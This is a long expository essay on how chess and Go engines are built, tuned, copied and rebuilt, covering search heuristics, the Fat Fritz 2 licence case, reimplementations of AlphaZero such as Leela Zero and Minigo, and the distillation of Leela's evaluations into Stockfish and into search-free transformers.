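Suppose there are 35 moves, searching each one to full depth takes one unit of work, and each extra level doubles the work. Searching a move two levels less deeply then takes a quarter of a unit. If the engine searches the first three moves to full depth and the other 32 are all quiet moves that get the shallower search, the total falls from 35 units to 11, plus any searches it has to repeat at full depth. The engine can use the time it saves to look further ahead, but it may dismiss a quiet move whose point only becomes clear at full depth.

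A programmer with a working alpha-beta search can add these rules in about ten lines, without seeing anyone else's code. Finding the right numbers is harder. Many engines reduce the search by more when the move is further down the list and when more depth remains. A typical formula is

reduction = ln(depth) × ln(move number) / k

rounded down to a whole level. For the twentieth move with twelve levels to go, k = 2 gives a reduction of three levels and k = 1.75 gives four. The rules of chess provide no way to calculate the best k. It depends on how well the engine sorts its moves, what else it prunes and how reliable its evaluation is, so programmers have to find it by playing test games.

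Null-move pruning is just as easy to describe. The engine lets one side skip its turn and searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. *A More Human Way to Play Computer Chess* (2015) describes this as giving a player two moves in a row. If the side that passed is still doing so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the engine stops searching there, because a real move is nearly always at least as good as a pass. This assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the position worse, so programmers usually turn the rule off in simple endgames. They also have to tune the size of the depth reduction.

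### Public testing and the price of small gains

Stockfish's developers do this tuning in public. Since 2013 they have run proposed changes through Fishtest, a website that distributes test games to volunteers' computers. The site shows the altered code beside the result, so a rival can learn which ideas worked and which failed.

The number of games a test needs depends on how small a gain the developer wants to detect. If 60 per cent of games are draws and the rest divide evenly between wins and losses, the score of one game has a standard deviation of 0.32 points, and the average over n games has a standard error of 0.32/√n. A change that adds 50 Elo raises the expected score from 50 to about 57 per cent, a gain that is twice the standard error after about 80 games. A change that adds 2 Elo raises the score by only 0.29 of a percentage point, so meeting the same standard takes about 48,000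 games. At a minute per game, that would take one processor core more than a month, or a thousand volunteers' cores less than an hour.

A programmer can show on one home computer that a new technique such as late move reductions works, but tuning its constants takes a great deal of computing. In an open-source engine the constants are in the code, so anyone who copies the whole program gets them without repeating the tuning. A programmer who moves only one technique into another engine benefits less from its constants, because the best values depend on the surrounding search and evaluation. That programmer will have to repeat many of the test games used for tuning.

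### Sudden gains and similar moves

Testers also look for copying by comparing the moves that engines choose. On rebel13.nl, Whittington and Ed Schröder, programmer of the engine Rebel, reported a 2019 comparison of 135 engines. They gave each engine 8,238 positions and let it look only one move ahead, so that its choice depended mostly on its evaluation function. Apparently unrelated engines agreed on about 35 to 40 per cent of the positions. The two testers treated 60 per cent agreement as a warning sign, but admitted that this threshold was more or less arbitrary. Both had defended Rajlich, although Schröder had originally signed the complaint against him.

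In several engines, similarity to a strong rival rose along with the rating:

| Versions | Rating | Compared with | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shredder 12 to 13 | 2,955 to 3,270 | Stockfish 7 | 45% | 65% |
| Houdini 4 to 5 | 3,240 to 3,421 | Stockfish 7 | 40% | 62% |
| Komodo 8 to 9 | 3,235 to 3,343 | Houdini 5 | 49% | 63% |
| Crafty 22.0 to 23.3 | 2,537 to 2,758 | Fruit 2.1 | 44% | 57% |

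Schröder and Whittington concluded that it makes sense to borrow from stronger evaluation functions. The table doesn't show how much of each gain came from borrowing, since the engines' programmers could have improved their search at the same time, and Shredder's two versions were several years apart. Similarity also doesn't show which program borrowed from the other. Komodo 9, for example, came out before Houdini 5, so it can't have copied the finished Houdini 5.

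An engine can also resemble another without containing any of its code. In the forum thread *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections*, Jan Brouwer pointed out that a developer could imitate a competitor just by observing its moves, which would produce very high similarity without breaching copyright. Strelka's author said he had done something like this when he tuned his evaluation to match Rybka's.

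The suspicion about Houdini proved well founded. In March 2020 someone anonymously posted what they said was the source code of Houdini 6. It bore a "striking resemblance" to Stockfish's, according to Lichess' *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1*. It became part of a lawsuit.

### Fat Fritz 2 and the licence case

In February 2021 ChessBase began selling Fat Fritz 2 and advertised it as the new number one engine. It used nearly the same search code as Stockfish but a different neural network. *Chessbase, Stockfish Reach Settlement Over License Violation Claim* reports that the teams behind Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero objected that the engine was Stockfish with minimal changes, that ChessBase had broken the GPL and that its claims about playing strength were false.

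Two Stockfish developers, Tord Romstad and Stéphane Nicolet, terminated ChessBase's licence and sued in Munich in the summer of 2021. They had already secured a recall of the Fat Fritz 2 DVD and an end to sales of Houdini 6, according to Stockfish's *Our lawsuit against ChessBase*. At a hearing in July 2022, the judge agreed that developers could terminate the licence but asked the parties to try to settle.

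The Munich court, Landgericht München I (2022), recorded the settlement between ChessBase and the Stockfish developers on 7 November. Both sides agreed that Fat Fritz 2 and Houdini 6 had not met the terms of the GPL. ChessBase agreed not to distribute Stockfish for a year, after which it would get its licence back. It also had to appoint a compliance officer for free software and make only truthful, provable claims about playing strength. The developers asked for no damages. FSFE's *Copyleft-licensed chess engine wins legal case against proprietary counterpart* (2022) describes the suit as one of the first to seek a permanent end to a company's free-software licence.

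The settlement also requires any network that ChessBase offers for use with Stockfish to carry the GPL or a compatible licence, even if the program loads the weights from a separate file. ChessBase is bound because it agreed to this term, not because a court ruled that a network trained for an open-source engine falls under that engine's licence, so another company could still dispute the point.

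Fat Fritz 2 and Stockfish had nearly the same search, so a match between them would show how much the change of network affected playing strength. The settlement includes no such measurement. The Stockfish developers thought that buyers got "very little added value", but they were a party to the dispute. At the draw rate used above, confirming a 5-point lead would take nearly 8,000 games, and the result would depend on the version of Stockfish used. Stockfish 13 came out on 19 February, within weeks of Fat Fritz 2, so a lead over the previous version might already have been out of date.

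### Copying that leaves no record

These cases came to light because the engines were successful. Rybka was world champion, and the panel treated its sudden rise in strength as a reason for suspicion. No one would have investigated a programmer who copied Fruit and gained nothing, so the known cases probably overstate how much copying usually helps.

The documented cases also understate how often chess engines are copied. Houdini's sellers presented it as an original program for years before the settlement over its use of Stockfish code. At the 2003 world championship, the programmer of List refused to let officials inspect his code. The ICGA disqualified him for refusing, without determining whether he had copied another engine.

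Continued development also hides an engine's origins. In the test on rebel13.nl, versions of Stockfish one year apart chose the same move 74 per cent of the time. This fell to 50 per cent after five years and 39 per cent after nine, about the same as for unrelated engines. Fruit 2.3 agreed with Fruit 2.1 on 59 per cent of the positions, so even a direct successor could fall below the warning line. Because the test switches off most of the search, it can't detect borrowed search heuristics, which are the easiest part of an engine to copy from a description.

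Cases of failed copying are even harder to find. One rare example is an early version of Rybka that contained Crafty's code. Investigators had a reason to examine it only because its successor won four world titles.

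## Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero from the published papers

Programmers who copied Fruit had its source code, and those who copied Rybka had an executable they could disassemble. DeepMind released no source code, executable or weights for AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero. Anyone who wanted an equivalent program had to write the code from the papers and pay for the training. Several groups tried this from late 2017 onwards, mostly in public. Their experience is good evidence of how much people can reproduce from a published algorithm without the weights.

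### What DeepMind spent

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, once with a network of 20 residual blocks for three days on 4.9 million games, and once with 40 blocks for 40 days on 29 million games. It used 64 graphics cards (GPUs) to adjust the weights, but didn't say how many chips played the games. Playing the games probably took more computation.

AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds to choose each move in self-play. If a game lasts 250 moves, it takes 100 seconds, and 4.9 million games played one after another would take about 15.5 years. Yuandong Tian of Facebook gives the same figure for a single GPU in his slides, *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have run about 1,900 games at once.

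*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, an outside estimate, calculates that the computing needed to repeat the published experiments would cost about $35 million. It assumes that each self-play game occupied a machine with four of Google's TPU chips. DeepMind never confirmed this, and the true cost would be lower if several games shared a machine.

David Silver, who led the project, said in a video quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* that people assume machine learning is all about big data and massive computation, but that AlphaGo Zero showed "algorithms matter much more". AlphaGo Zero did need far fewer training games than its predecessor, which supports his claim about importance. But for a rival trying to copy it, the computing was harder to obtain than the algorithm, which the paper had already described.

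DeepMind disclosed more about AlphaZero. The preprint by Silver and colleagues lists 5,000 TPUs for self-play and 64 newer ones for adjusting the weights, but the final paper lists 16 instead of 64. In chess, AlphaZero trained for nine hours and passed Stockfish after four. In Go, the final version trained for 13 days, according to a blog post from the chip-design company Cadence. Self-play therefore took about five chip-years for chess and 178 for Go.

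### Four rebuilds

| Project | Began | Source of computing | Strength reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero (Go) | Late 2017 | Volunteers' computers | Strongest open-source Go program until spring 2018 |
| Minigo (Go) | November 2017 | Google: about 1,000 processor cores at first, later 800 TPUs | Level with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo after a ten-day run |
| ELF OpenGo (Go) | Early 2018 | Facebook: 2,000 GPUs | Beat top professionals 20–0 in spring 2018 |
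| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | January 2018 | Volunteers' computers | Beat Stockfish over 100 games in May 2019 |

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had already written a Go engine called Leela, based Leela Zero closely on the AlphaGo Zero paper. He warned users that the program came without weights. With DeepMind's weights and a few TPUs, it would be about as strong as AlphaGo Zero, but recomputing those weights would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware. A thousand volunteers running their computers continuously would need more than a year and a half.

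Facebook did not need volunteers to build ELF OpenGo. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) announced the release of the program and its trained network on 2 May, when the project was at most four months old. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that a prototype trained in April won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. The prototype ran on one GPU and took up to 50 seconds a move, while the professionals had no time limit. It also beat a Leela Zero network from the same month by 980 games to 18, a lead of about 700 Elo.

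The team couldn't repeat this success at first because it had changed the code while the prototype was training. It later did a clean run from random weights, with 2,000 GPUs playing games and eight adjusting the weights. The run produced 20 million games in 16 days and reached superhuman strength after nine. No professional played the final network in those matches, so Tian and colleagues inferred its strength from its results against the prototype, which it led by about 150 Elo.

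Go enthusiasts built Minigo, with some computing supplied by Google. The team stressed that they were independent of DeepMind and wanted readable code more than a champion program. According to the abstract of *Minigo* (2019), ten days on 800 TPUs eventually produced a network that could play evenly against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

That run used about 22 TPU-years and ELF's used 88 GPU-years. The totals aren't directly comparable. Tian and colleagues calculated that one of their GPUs generated moves at less than half the speed of DeepMind's TPU workers, even with 32 self-play processes running on each GPU.

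Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, started Leela Chess Zero by adapting Pascutto's Go program. Albert Silver reported in *Leela Chess Zero: AlphaZero for the PC* that by late April 2018, about two months into the work, it was rated about 2,700 on good hardware. That is grandmaster strength, but hundreds of points below the best engines. By November, a developer had counted 10 million games and 330 networks.

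### Settings missing from the papers

Tian and colleagues compared their settings with DeepMind's and marked several of DeepMind's as unknown. The papers gave no value for c, the constant in the search formula that controls how readily the program explores moves other than the one it rates highest. They also did not make clear whether the training targets should follow the visit counts throughout a game or switch to the single most visited move after move 30, as move selection did in self-play.

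Another unknown was the size of the "virtual loss". To keep its chips busy, the program evaluates several positions at once, so it needs to stop every search thread from following the same line. It does so by temporarily counting a loss against each move that a thread is already exploring. The Facebook team chose a loss of 1 and then tested other values against it:

| Virtual loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
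|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the default | 22% | 37% | 49% | 50% | 32% | 36% | 30% |

Choosing 0.1 would have lowered playing strength by about 220 Elo, while anything between 0.5 and 1 was fine. The constant c didn't need an exact value either. In a shortened training run, 1.5 did clearly better than 0.5 or 5, but the Minigo team saw no real difference between 0.8 and 2. A competent programmer with enough computing power to run the tests could find a good value for either setting.

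A larger difference came from a change that DeepMind did publish. AlphaGo Zero tested each new network in 400 games and used it for self-play only if it won at least 55 per cent. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest network. When the Facebook team switched to AlphaZero's method, their hardware played games more than five times as fast, because no machine had to wait for another. They then trained a small network with each method for 12 hours, and the one trained with AlphaZero's method beat the other 100–0.

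DeepMind filled some of the gaps in December 2018 by publishing detailed pseudocode with the final AlphaZero paper. In the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018), Matthew Lai, who worked on the project, said that releasing the real code would take a lot of work because it was closely tied to Google's systems. The team felt that "it's our ideas and algorithms that are important, not our implementation". The settings he posted include a c that starts at 1.25 and a store of the latest million games to train on. Facebook had used a c of 1.5 and a store of half a million games. Its prototype had beaten professionals eight months before the pseudocode appeared.

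### Minigo's year of stalled runs

Minigo took longer, for reasons detailed in its log, *Results*. The first run, on a small 9×9 board, lasted two weeks in November 2017. The team had completely misapplied batch normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and this had probably slowed learning by a factor of ten. The program still improved quickly, so they thought the code worked.

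The error carried over to the full-size board, where there were others too. The schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was wrong by a factor of ten. The team also played 12,500 games with each network because they had read in the paper that DeepMind played 25,000. But when they divided DeepMind's total of roughly five million games by its 700 networks, they got about 7,000 per network. A rewrite of the data code then introduced a bug, so the next network trained on what was effectively noise.

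The team also lacked computing power until July 2018, when it got about 600 TPUs. A full run then took two weeks. The first produced 14 million games and a network that won every game against the professionals who tried it but couldn't beat the best Leela Zero network. The next run produced 22 million games, about as many as the team attributed to AlphaZero's first Go run, but its network couldn't beat Leela Zero's best either.

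One possible cause was the share of self-play games that the program played to the end instead of resigning when it was far behind. The team could use these games to check whether the program resigned too early, but they are long and include many positions whose outcome is already clear. DeepMind had published a figure of 10 per cent. Minigo had used 5, then 20, and went back to 10 for the second TPU run. The new networks convincingly beat the old ones, but the team had changed several other things at once and couldn't say which change had helped.

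The most important problem was the starting value for untried moves in the search. A move that the search hasn't tried has no average value Q, so the programmer must supply one. The AlphaGo Zero paper gave zero, which means an even game on its scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. This seemed wrong to the Minigo team, because to a player who is behind, every untried move would look better than the moves already examined. They started each untried move at the average value of the current position instead.

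Suppose a player is behind and the search has spent 100 simulations on a favourite move with P = 0.5 and an average value of −0.2. With c set to 1, the selection formula gives that move a score of −0.15. Two untried moves, which the network rates at 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent, score as follows:

| Starting value | Score of the 2% move | Score of the 0.1% move | What the search does next |
|---|---|---|---|
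| 0 (even game) | 0.20 | 0.01 | Tries both, and other unlikely moves too |
| −0.2 (current average) | 0.00 | −0.19 | Tries only the 2% move |
| −1 (loss) | −0.80 | −0.99 | Goes deeper into the favourite |

If untried moves start as losses, the search doesn't try the move with a 2 per cent prior probability until the position has had about 1,650 visits, more than AlphaZero's 800 simulations or AlphaGo Zero's 1,600. The search therefore explores a few lines very deeply.

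In September 2018 the Minigo team tried a starting value of zero for untried moves and stopped after three unstable days. During a later run they learned from the Leela Chess Zero forums that AlphaGo Zero had initially valued untried moves as losses. This would match the published value of zero if DeepMind's program scored results from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. The team began treating untried moves as losses at about the 280th network of that run. Minigo's strength rose sharply, and it soon beat the Leela Zero network that had been its target. A new run that used this setting from the start ended up slightly stronger.

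That run also had a new system for handling data, but the team changed the starting value partway through, so the timing points to that change as the cause. The team also worried that the new networks might be beating the old ones only in "ladders", where one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board and a single long line of play decides whether the stones escape. The improved Minigo was the team's first version to read ladders consistently, but its wins against outside programs persuaded them that the gain was broader.

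Tian and colleagues had a different explanation for why their own program never fully mastered ladders. They suspected that this type of network is poorly suited to ladders and has to memorise specific cases. Minigo used the same type of network, so at least in its case the search setting was a large part of the problem.

### Why bugs look like a shortage of computing

A program that learns by self-play can improve despite serious errors in its training. The Facebook team accidentally reduced the weight of the move-probability term in training to 1/362 of its proper value, and the program still reached a good amateur level before its progress became very slow. Tian also found that training with badly mixed data still worked about a third of the time.

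This makes mistakes hard to notice. An ordinary bug crashes a program or produces nonsense, but a mistake here usually just slows improvement, as having too few chips would. To find out which is the cause, the team has to change one thing and train again, which takes a lot of computing on a full-size board. Minigo's members could not test their ideas properly until a full run took as little as two weeks.

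Some faults also make themselves worse. During ELF's training, the network began to overestimate White's chances, so Black resigned games it could have won. Those games went into the training data as White wins, which strengthened the original error. The team stopped this by sampling equal numbers of White and Black wins from the stored games.

### How much delay came from each cause

ELF is the clearest example of a project with plenty of computing power. Its final run took nine days to reach superhuman strength, but Tian's team needed three or four months to get from the start of the project to the matches against professionals. Most of that time must have gone into writing the system and getting it to work. Using the DeepMind papers, a well-equipped team could therefore catch up within about six months of AlphaGo Zero's publication, but not on the first attempt.

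Before July 2018, the Minigo team had too little computing power and too many bugs, and nobody can say how much each delayed the project. After that, Minigo could play as many games in two weeks as AlphaGo Zero had in its three-day run, and could go on to play several times more, so the remaining delay of a few months was due to missing know-how.

Pascutto's Leela Zero was usable from the start, but in April 2018 its best network was still smaller than AlphaGo Zero's and lost almost every game to a program that Facebook had begun later. Leela Chess Zero took about 16 months to win a match against Stockfish, which AlphaZero had surpassed after four hours of training. Part of the difference is that Stockfish had improved in the meantime, but most of it is probably because Leela Chess Zero trained on volunteers' computers and AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs.

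A team has to pay for computing every time it trains from scratch, but once one team has discovered know-how, others can reuse it. One project passed the correct starting value to another in a forum post. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* treats this pooling of results as a way to check research when its makers withhold details. Better methods can also reduce the computing bill, as they did for the later Go program KataGo.

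### What released weights made possible

Facebook published ELF's code, its trained networks and its 20 million self-play games. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could then run a superhuman Go program without repeating the 88 GPU-years of training or understanding how the training worked.

ELF and Leela Zero both followed DeepMind's design, so their networks were interchangeable, as the paper on KataGo, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), notes. A user could load ELF's weights into Leela Zero's engine and search with them, without the trouble of averaging two networks.

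In the forum thread *LZ's progression*, a user called Vargo reported a match run in this way between ELF's second network and a recent Leela Zero network, with equal time per move. ELF's network won 19 games to 18. A match this short can't rule out a difference of 100 Elo in either direction, but it suggests that Leela Zero had made up most of the 700 points by which it once trailed ELF's prototype.

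Leela Zero's developers added games played by the stronger ELF networks to their own training data, which probably sped up its learning, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. A poster in the thread *so basically leela zero has made 0 progress in the last 4mo* thought that Leela Zero's choices in one corner opening were coming to resemble ELF's. Leela Zero was no longer an independent rebuild once the ELF games were added, so the Minigo team compared Minigo with network 157, the last Leela Zero network from before then.

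A copied network also has the original's faults. Facebook (2019) acknowledged that ELF never fully learned ladders, which beginners typically understand, so anyone who ran its weights had the same weakness. Fixing this would take more training or a change to the search.

Tencent also released a trained network for its program PhoenixGo, which Plaat still lists among the available reimplementations in 2026. DeepMind had never released its weights, but newcomers to Go programming no longer needed them because they could download several strong networks for free.

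### Leela Chess Zero after the rebuild

Leela Chess Zero entered the Top Chess Engine Championship in April 2018 and had climbed from the lower divisions to the final by the following winter. The Chessprogramming wiki gives the results of its first three finals, each of 100 games against Stockfish:

| Season | Final ended | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
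| 14 | February 2019 | 9 | 81 | 10 | 49½–50½ |
| 15 | May 2019 | 14 | 79 | 7 | 53½–46½ |
| 17 | April 2020 | 17 | 71 | 12 | 52½–47½ |

Over the 300 games, Leela scored just under 52 per cent against Stockfish, a lead of about 13 Elo, which could be due to chance. The two engines were about equal on the tournament's hardware. Leela's volunteers reached this level by working from a published method, even though Stockfish had a long head start and its own large testing network. Stockfish won the final of season 18, later in 2020.

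Leela's developers set out to copy AlphaZero, but in 2022 they replaced its type of network with transformers. A rival today can start from Leela's published networks instead of repeating the years of self-play that produced them.

Leela missed the final in season 16, in the autumn of 2019, finishing third behind Stockfish and AllieStein. AllieStein's network had learned from examples supplied to it instead of from its own self-play.

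## Engines trained on other engines' games and evaluations

Stockfish's developers soon took up AllieStein's method of learning from supplied examples. In 2020 they added a small neural network that had learned from Stockfish's own search, and in 2021 they began training it on positions that Leela had evaluated. Leela's weights wouldn't have fitted Stockfish's differently designed network, but the network could still learn from Leela's evaluations, a technique called distillation.

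### How Stockfish's network works

Yu Nasu introduced the efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE) in 2018 for shogi engines, and Hisayori Noda, known as Nodchip, built it into a version of Stockfish, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*. The first chess version, which cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes in detail, takes in a position as a long list of yes-or-no facts. Each fact has the form "my king is on this square and that kind of piece is on that square". The king has 64 possible squares, the other piece has 64, and there are ten kinds of piece, five for each side. One unused input per king square is left over from shogi. The total is

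64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024

The network has two such lists, one from each king's point of view. No more than 30 inputs in a list are on at once, because a chess position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

Every input has its own column of 256 weights. The first layer adds up the columns of the inputs that are on, which gives 256 numbers for each king. The network limits each number to between 0 and 127, then passes all 512 through two layers of 32 units to produce a single score.

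When a knight moves from g1 to f3, one input in each list switches off and another switches on, so the engine subtracts one column and adds another. If one of the 256 numbers was 50, and its weights for the knight are 3 on g1 and 9 on f3, the new number is 50 − 3 + 9 = 56. A capture changes three inputs instead of two. A king move changes every input in that king's list, so the engine has to add up that list's columns from scratch.

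For an ordinary quiet move, updating both lists takes 1,024 additions and subtractions. Adding up 30 columns for each king would take about 15,000, and multiplying every input, including the zeros, by its weights would take about 21 million. This shortcut doesn't work for the later layers, but they have only about 17,500 weights. All the weights are small whole numbers, and an ordinary processor can multiply many at once, so the engine doesn't need a graphics card.

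Even so, the network halved Stockfish's speed, from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million. Leela's much larger network handled about 40,000.

### What the first networks added

The developers trained the network on positions that the older Stockfish had scored by searching to a moderate depth with its hand-written evaluation function. The network therefore learned to estimate in one step what the engine had needed a search to find, and Stockfish could then run its usual search using these better estimates. A commenter on cp4space's post believed that the developers had already repeated the process by the time they merged the network, using Stockfish with one network to score positions for the next.

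Stockfish's developers announced the change in August 2020 and put the gain at more than 80 Elo points. With ten seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move, the network beat the hand-written evaluation by 93 Elo points over 60,000 games. With twice the time and eight processor threads, it won by 89 Elo points over 40,000 games. Both sides used Stockfish's search, so these tests come close to isolating the effect of the evaluation, an ablation nobody carried out on Rybka.

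The gain depended on the conditions, however. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports a 600-game tournament that Chess.com held before the merger. Leela finished first, Stockfish with the network second and Stockfish 11 third, with almost equal scores.

Stockfish itself had labelled the positions used to train these first networks, so they contained no knowledge from a stronger rival. The gain came from Nasu's design and the computing used to make the labels. Other programmers could copy the design as easily as late move reductions, and by April 2021 almost all the top engines had a version of NNUE, according to the Leela Chess Zero blog. Each team could make its own labels or train on someone else's.

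### Leela's evaluations in Stockfish

Leela Chess Zero's developers offered their training data in an April Fools' post, *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021). The joke was a version of Leela with an NNUE network, but the post included a working tool that converted Leela's training files into the format NNUE trainers use. For each position, the files record the move Leela played, the move its search rated best and an evaluation of each, and the user can choose which evaluation to train on.

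On 14 June 2021 the Leela Chess Zero project announced that Stockfish's latest network had been trained on Leela's data. *The importance of open data* (Leela Chess Zero, 2021) explains that the project releases this data under the Open Database License. Anyone may use the data, even to build a rival engine, but anyone who publishes an adapted database must offer it on the same terms.

Stockfish 14 came out soon afterwards. Stockfish's developers credited its more accurate evaluation to two major steps:

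- **Data.** They combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish, and called the freedom to do so "essential for the progress made".
- **Network design.** They made the network larger, improved its handling of large material imbalances and let it specialise in different phases of the game. They also had a new training program that used graphics cards and could produce a good network in a couple of hours.

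Against Stockfish 13, the new version won four times as many pairs of games as it lost. The developers didn't say how much each step contributed to the improvement, and they had also refined the search.

The best estimate of the gain from Leela's data alone is about 20 Elo. In the forum thread *Leela data worth +20 elo* (2022), Dietrich Kappe, who had trained networks for other engines, reported that Stockfish's developers had measured this gain when they tested a mixture of Leela and Stockfish data against Stockfish data alone. It is less than a quarter of what the first NNUE networks had gained over hand-written evaluation.

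This is the value of Leela's data to an engine whose own evaluations were already very good training labels. A weaker engine would probably gain more. Ed Schröder, the programmer of Rebel, guessed that an engine rated 3,200 would gain about 100 points. Stockfish's own labels were also no longer a clean baseline. In July 2021, Apostol asked in *NNUE training set generation* how programmers made their training data. One person replied that all of Stockfish's recent networks had started from the weights of earlier ones, and Connor McMonigle replied that Leela had labelled most of Stockfish 14's training positions.

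### Know-how in mixing the data

Kappe had tried mixing data from two engines, and his networks were always worse than those trained on the first engine's data alone. Tomasz Sobczyk, who had helped to write Stockfish's new trainer, replied that training on Stockfish's data first and the mixture afterwards had always worked better than using the mixture from the beginning, though he called the reason "still a mystery".

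The developers also left out positions where the best move was a capture or the king was in check, since a quick evaluation is unreliable there. For the remaining positions, Sobczyk gave the training target as

λ × (expected result according to the evaluation) + (1 − λ) × (actual result)

If Leela's evaluation implies an expected result of 0.75 but the player lost, λ = 0.8 gives a target of 0.60. With λ = 1, the loss has no effect and the target stays at 0.75. A λ of about 0.8 worked best until the developers began skipping some positions where the evaluation and the result disagreed. After that, λ = 1 worked best for the mixed data.

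Stockfish's developers publicly describe the data and settings used to train each new network when they add it to the code, so a rival can learn the method without repeating their failed experiments.

### From Stockfish 14 to Stockfish 19

Leela's role in the training has grown since then. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, was trained on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For the newest release, Stockfish 19 (September 2026), the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network rescore all of them.

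Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo stronger than Stockfish 18, which was up to 46 Elo stronger than Stockfish 17. Both gains come partly from design changes. Version 18 gave the network inputs for threatened pieces and refined the search. Version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns, removed a second, smaller network and adjusted the training to account for weights being rounded to whole numbers. The 20-point estimate from 2022 therefore remains the closest thing to a separate measurement of the effect of Leela's data.

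Stockfish now outrates Leela, the engine whose evaluations it learned from. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a leading computer rating list had Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444. With that lead, Stockfish would score about 77 points in 100 games against Leela, though the comparison depends on the hardware available to each engine. Stockfish can overtake Leela because it takes only evaluations from it and applies what it has learned to far more positions per second, in its own well-tested search.

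### DeepMind's transformer without search

A student model that doesn't search better shows how much of a teacher's strength can be learned from the teacher's outputs. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days, or about 24 years.

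Stockfish gives its scores in hundredths of a pawn. The team turned them into winning chances with the formula

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × score))

so a one-pawn advantage becomes 59 per cent and a three-pawn advantage 75 per cent. They divided the range from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 bins and trained transformers to predict the right bin. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest expected winning chance.

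The team then held a tournament between its networks and several engines:

| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's value network, without search | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms for each legal move (the teacher) | 2,711 | 99.8% |
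| Leela with 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds for the position | 2,935 | 100.0% |

The largest transformer finished 412 Elo points behind its teacher, a gap that corresponds to scoring about 9 points in 100 games against it. The teacher was Stockfish playing below its usual strength, because it had to spend as long on hopeless moves as on promising ones. Stockfish was rated 224 points higher when it could divide roughly the same total time freely among the moves.

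The transformer reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on Lichess. In winning positions, it could switch between winning plans without ever finishing the game. To prevent this, the program played Stockfish's choice whenever the transformer gave all of its top five moves a winning chance above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this.

Memorisation can't account for the result, since fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data. But the network did play worse in positions unlike those Stockfish had labelled. The smallest transformer's Lichess rating fell from 2,054 to 1,539 when it played a variant of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back rank.

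Ruoss and colleagues describe Stockfish 16's network as trained on evaluations from an earlier Stockfish with hand-written heuristics. That is true of the first networks, from 2020, but the developers had been using Leela's evaluations since 2021. Some of what Ruoss and colleagues' transformer learned from Stockfish therefore probably came from Leela's self-play.

### Which outputs a student needs

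A rival may see only an engine's moves, or may also see its scores. Ruoss and colleagues compared these cases by training small transformers on three kinds of label and playing them against one another. They did this once with labels from the same games and once with 40 million labels of each kind. The ratings are relative to the network that saw only the best move:

| Label | Same games | Same number of labels |
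|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's score for every legal move | +492 | +252 |
| Stockfish's score for the position | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move only | 0 | 0 |

Scoring every move helped mainly because it yields about 30 labels per position. With the same number of labels, it was no better than scoring the position alone. Students that saw only the best move were about 250 points weaker in both comparisons, which suggests that an engine's owner can make distillation harder by publishing games without evaluations. The team suspected that a student would lose much less strength if it could see the teacher's ratings of all the moves.

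More labels generally produced better networks. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million weights or more began to overfit, meaning that they got better on the training positions but worse on new ones. The overfitting disappeared with 100,000 games, and accuracy was higher still with a million. Variety mattered as well. The team removed duplicate positions in the main experiments, and when they instead let common openings appear as often as in real games, puzzle accuracy fell from 83 to 50 per cent.

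More accurate labels made less difference. A small transformer solved 84.0 per cent of the puzzles when Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each label and 83.3 per cent when it spent ten times as long. A larger network might have benefited more from the extra accuracy.

### Leela as the teacher

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a 191-million-weight transformer on self-play games by Leela, which searched 600 positions for each move. The transformer had the same two training targets as AlphaZero, visit shares and game results.

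Without search, it reached a rating of 2,374 by playing its first-choice move and 2,466 by evaluating the position after each legal move. DeepMind's largest transformer was rated 2,299 on the same scale and needed 427 billion arithmetic operations a move, while the first-choice version needed 7.6 billion.

The two projects differ in network design as well as in teacher. Monroe and colleagues' network can change how strongly it connects any two squares depending on the position, whereas DeepMind's treated the board as a line of squares. In a separate test of small networks trained on the same data, this feature added 83 Elo compared with a simpler way of encoding the squares. With Leela's full search, the new network was more than 100 Elo stronger than an older network of similar size, so the design improved play with search as well as without it.

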